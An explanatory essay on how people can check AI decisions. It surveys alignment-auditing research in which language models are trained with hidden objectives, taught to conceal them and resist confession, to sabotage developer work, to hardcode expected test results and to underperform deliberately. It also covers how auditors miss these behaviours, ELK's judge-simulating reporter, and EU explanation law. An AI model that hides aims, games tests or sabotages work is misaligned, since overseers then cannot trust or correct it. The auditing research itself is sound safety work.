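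People could check a machine's decisions if someone wrote down reasons for them. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a system's unstated working assumptions into written claims, each with its evidence and limits, for experts to endorse or reject. For example, if an AI system reviews software using rules of thumb from old projects, a senior engineer could strike out the obsolete ones. This would improve the written rules, but someone would still have to test whether the system follows them.

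In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that people can justifiably trust the results of a reliable computer method without understanding each output. They look for evidence of reliability in four places: tests of the program against its specification and against the world, checks that its results survive small changes in the assumptions, the history of similar methods, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Karin Jongsma later argued that such evidence can justify a doctor in believing a program's result, but that whether she should act on it also depends on what the patient wants.

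All these grounds are weaker when new cases differ from the tested ones. Gillies notes that a falling barometer is a good sign of rain, and imagines a company confirming this with an app on millions of phones. If a hacker then lowers the readings, that won't bring rain, and no amount of earlier data would have revealed this. A loan program that favours applicants with a certain brand of phone could fail in the same way once applicants hear about it. Aspirin has an advantage because patients can't change how it works by learning what it responds to.

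Gillies therefore proposes judging each application separately, and accepts know-how for translation but not for verdicts. In 2024 he thought self-driving cars were unlikely to become a reality, partly because a few sticky notes on a stop sign can keep a network from recognizing it, but such cars now carry passengers. The strangeness of a system's errors seems less important than how often they occur, how much harm they do and whether anyone can catch them in time.

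The second premise is therefore false as it stands, since a good record can justify relying on a system when future cases resemble past ones. But people want more than accuracy from a serious decision. Someone who goes to prison or loses a job is owed reasons she can challenge, and a low error rate doesn't provide them.

### Looking for dispositions that researchers planted

To test how well audits work, researchers need a system with a disposition that they know about and the auditors don't. Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents describing 52 invented biases in the models that score answers during reward training, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training, some of it by reward, taught the language model to cater to these biases and to hide that it was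 doing so.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three uncovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. One failure is limited evidence about what auditors can learn through conversation. The training data also contained documents that explicitly described the biases, and auditors of an ordinary system couldn't expect to find such documents.

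Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using preference pairs instead of reward training. The model also learned to exploit five biases that they had left out of the preference training. This suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to produce what the scorer rates highly, and not just a list of habits. Persistent questioning made it confess at first, but after training against confession it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the biases.

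The researchers also found an internal feature that activated when the model catered to a bias, whether by quoting a country's population or recommending a film. But the feature also activated on chemistry terms, and its activity alone doesn't show that it causes the behaviour.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can also reveal what it learned. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely. For a model with the 52 biases, these included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one of the biases. On Spanish text, they included colour words, which matched a supposed preference for colours in Spanish answers. An auditor who saw only the word "chocolate" would still have to work out why fine-tuning had made it more likely.

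Tests of inspection can also make the auditor's job too easy. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted aims such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six paired runs. But the researchers ranked features by comparing text that displayed the aim with text that didn't, and a real auditor wouldn't know which texts to compare.

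### How often auditors find them

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes replacing them with AI agents. Anthropic gave its agents the model from Marks and colleagues' game. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

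Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a broader test with 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or making up citations, into four models in different ways. They also trained all the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

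The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools for inspecting the target's internals helped with some of the easier models but lowered success by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

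The auditor sometimes had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool found internal features for the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the auditor detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the same tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it, because the tool suggested a subject to ask about.

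These success rates are a poor measure of false accusations, because an auditor could make nine bad guesses and still succeed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) allowed an AI auditor to conclude that a model had no hidden quirk. The auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk. Under two prompts, it correctly found no quirk about half the time. Under a third, which forbade the model to deny having a goal, it was right in only 8% of trials. It usually reported a hidden goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up, so a confession is poor evidence when the model isn't allowed to deny having a goal.

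Auditors do better when a model misbehaves openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours. The AI auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

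One clear act of sabotage can establish that a model is disposed to sabotage under some conditions. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the model has no such disposition, because the result depends on how the auditor searched. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had AI auditors invent programming tasks that might lead a model to cheat, while a panel of other models scored the cheating from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, letting the auditor use a real codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, showing the auditor records of the target's earlier behaviour raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1.

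The target models had not changed. A summary of the earlier test, without any records, produced most of the increase, so the auditor had mainly learned how to construct a more tempting task. Neither resource had a consistent effect on two other kinds of misbehaviour. A developer can't use such a score to determine how often the model will cheat in use, because that depends on the tasks users give it.

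### Training a model to report what it learned

In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried to make a model's own account more useful by training the model to report.

1. They made hundreds of copies of one language model and trained each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks.
2. They attached the same small adapter to each copy and trained only the adapter, so that every copy would describe its own behaviour when asked.
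3. They collected reports from copies they had held back, and trained the adapter further to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.
4. They attached the finished adapter to new models and asked the same kind of question.

If copy $M_i$ has a behaviour with the correct description $b_i$, the second step looks for the adapter $A$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \log p_{M_i+A}(b_i \mid \text{question}).$$

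The adapter is the same for every copy, and the questions are general. To answer correctly for each copy, the adapter must therefore use something in the weights that differs between copies.

| Test | With the adapter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench: successful investigations | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| Models that secretly answer harmful requests in code: successful attempts to identify this | 57.8% | None given |
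| Model that pleases its scorer: behaviours admitted | 16 of 52 | 2 without the adapter |
| Models that deliberately underperform: answers claiming this | 33.0% | 15.8% from other misbehaving models |

On AuditBench, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but its lead over other tools may be very small, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their best tool. The grading was also lenient. A model that gives overlong answers could pass by reporting "issues with response length", without saying whether its answers were too long or too short. The model that pleases its scorer reported many separate behaviours but never stated the aim that connected them.

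The last row of the table shows why false alarms matter. Suppose one model in ten deliberately underperforms. By Bayes' rule, a single claim multiplies the odds by 33.0/15.8, or about 2.1, which raises the probability from 10% to 19%. An auditor should then investigate further, but should not accuse the model on that evidence. Asking many questions would give a steadier estimate of how often the model makes the claim. The auditor would still need to know how often a harmless model makes it, and Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models of the right kind for comparison. They acknowledge that false alarms are common because the adapter tends to report behaviours from its own training that the new model doesn't have.

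The method also works less well on behaviours the original model already had. In two tests, the adapter reported a planted behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had it. Developers face this harder case when they want to know what a model learned in its ordinary training.

Whether this is introspection depends partly on how the adapter gets its information. An adapter that changes only one layer, in the simplest possible way, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance on one model. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already accessible and needed only light prompting. But the adapter might be reading traces that training left in the weights, rather than the states that drive the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues removed some obvious cues from the training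 data, and they do not claim that the method produces introspection in the strict sense.

Researchers could test whether the reports are grounded by changing the states behind the behaviour and seeing whether the reports change too. But an auditor could use a reliable report even if it came from a trace, just as a doctor can use a rash to diagnose measles.

### A reporter that models its judge

Shenoy and colleagues knew the correct reports because they had planted the behaviours. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what happens when people must judge the answers for themselves. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. If a thief stole the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the predictor could represent the theft internally while correctly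 forecasting a video in which nothing seems wrong.

People could train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would reward the answers that seem right to them. Two very different reporters could do well:

- A *direct translator* finds out what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

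If the judges are never fooled during training, both reporters score 1. If they are fooled in a share $e$ of the cases, the human simulator still scores 1 but the direct translator scores $1-e$. With mistaken judgements in 2% of cases, training would favour the simulator by 100% to 98%. The two reporters give different answers when the picture fools everyone, and those are the cases in which people most need the truth.

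The reporter may have learned to report either the truth or the judge's opinion, just as the CoinRun agent could have learned to seek either the coin or the wall. Experimenters could easily test the CoinRun agent by moving the coin, because they could see where it was. To test the reporter, they need cases in which they know the judge is wrong, and they can create some by hiding information from the judge. But a reporter that passes this test might be simulating a better-informed judge, and it could still fail where nobody knows the answer.

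Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, such as penalising complicated reporters, and for each they described how training could still favour a simulator. Their failure to find a method that met their standard shows that a reporter's high score can't rule out a simulator. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one, because they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

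Introspection adapters avoid part of this problem because their training rewards descriptions of what researchers planted, not whatever a judge finds plausible. But auditors want to use them on dispositions that nobody planted or noticed. One useful test would use a model that gives worse advice to people from a particular town, in a way that readers would mistake for ordinary carelessness. The adapter's description would give the auditor new information if it named the town, but not if it only mentioned carelessness, which a reader would have reported anyway.

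### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data.

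The Court held that the person has to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

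Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people affected by some AI-assisted decisions ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different part of the Act but applies only to systems that count as high-risk. The Court's ruling already applies.

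Both laws place the duty on the organisation, so a system that can't explain itself isn't automatically illegal. An explanation worked out afterwards could satisfy the Court if it correctly describes how the result depended on the person's data. Gillies describes one method for producing such an explanation, LIME, which fits a simple formula to an opaque program's outputs for cases close to the one in question. Relying on a language model's own account of its decision would be much riskier, because the Court asked for the principles *actually* applied, and such accounts are often wrong.

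Article 86 may require less. An employer could perhaps describe the system's role and the main elements of a decision without knowing much about how the network reached its score. It is still uncertain how either law applies to a network whose principles nobody can state.

Even a true explanation can leave out what matters most. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €300 more a month. She would also have got it if she had lived two streets away, in a different postcode, but the bank never tested that. An auditor could find this out by submitting her application again with only the postcode changed.
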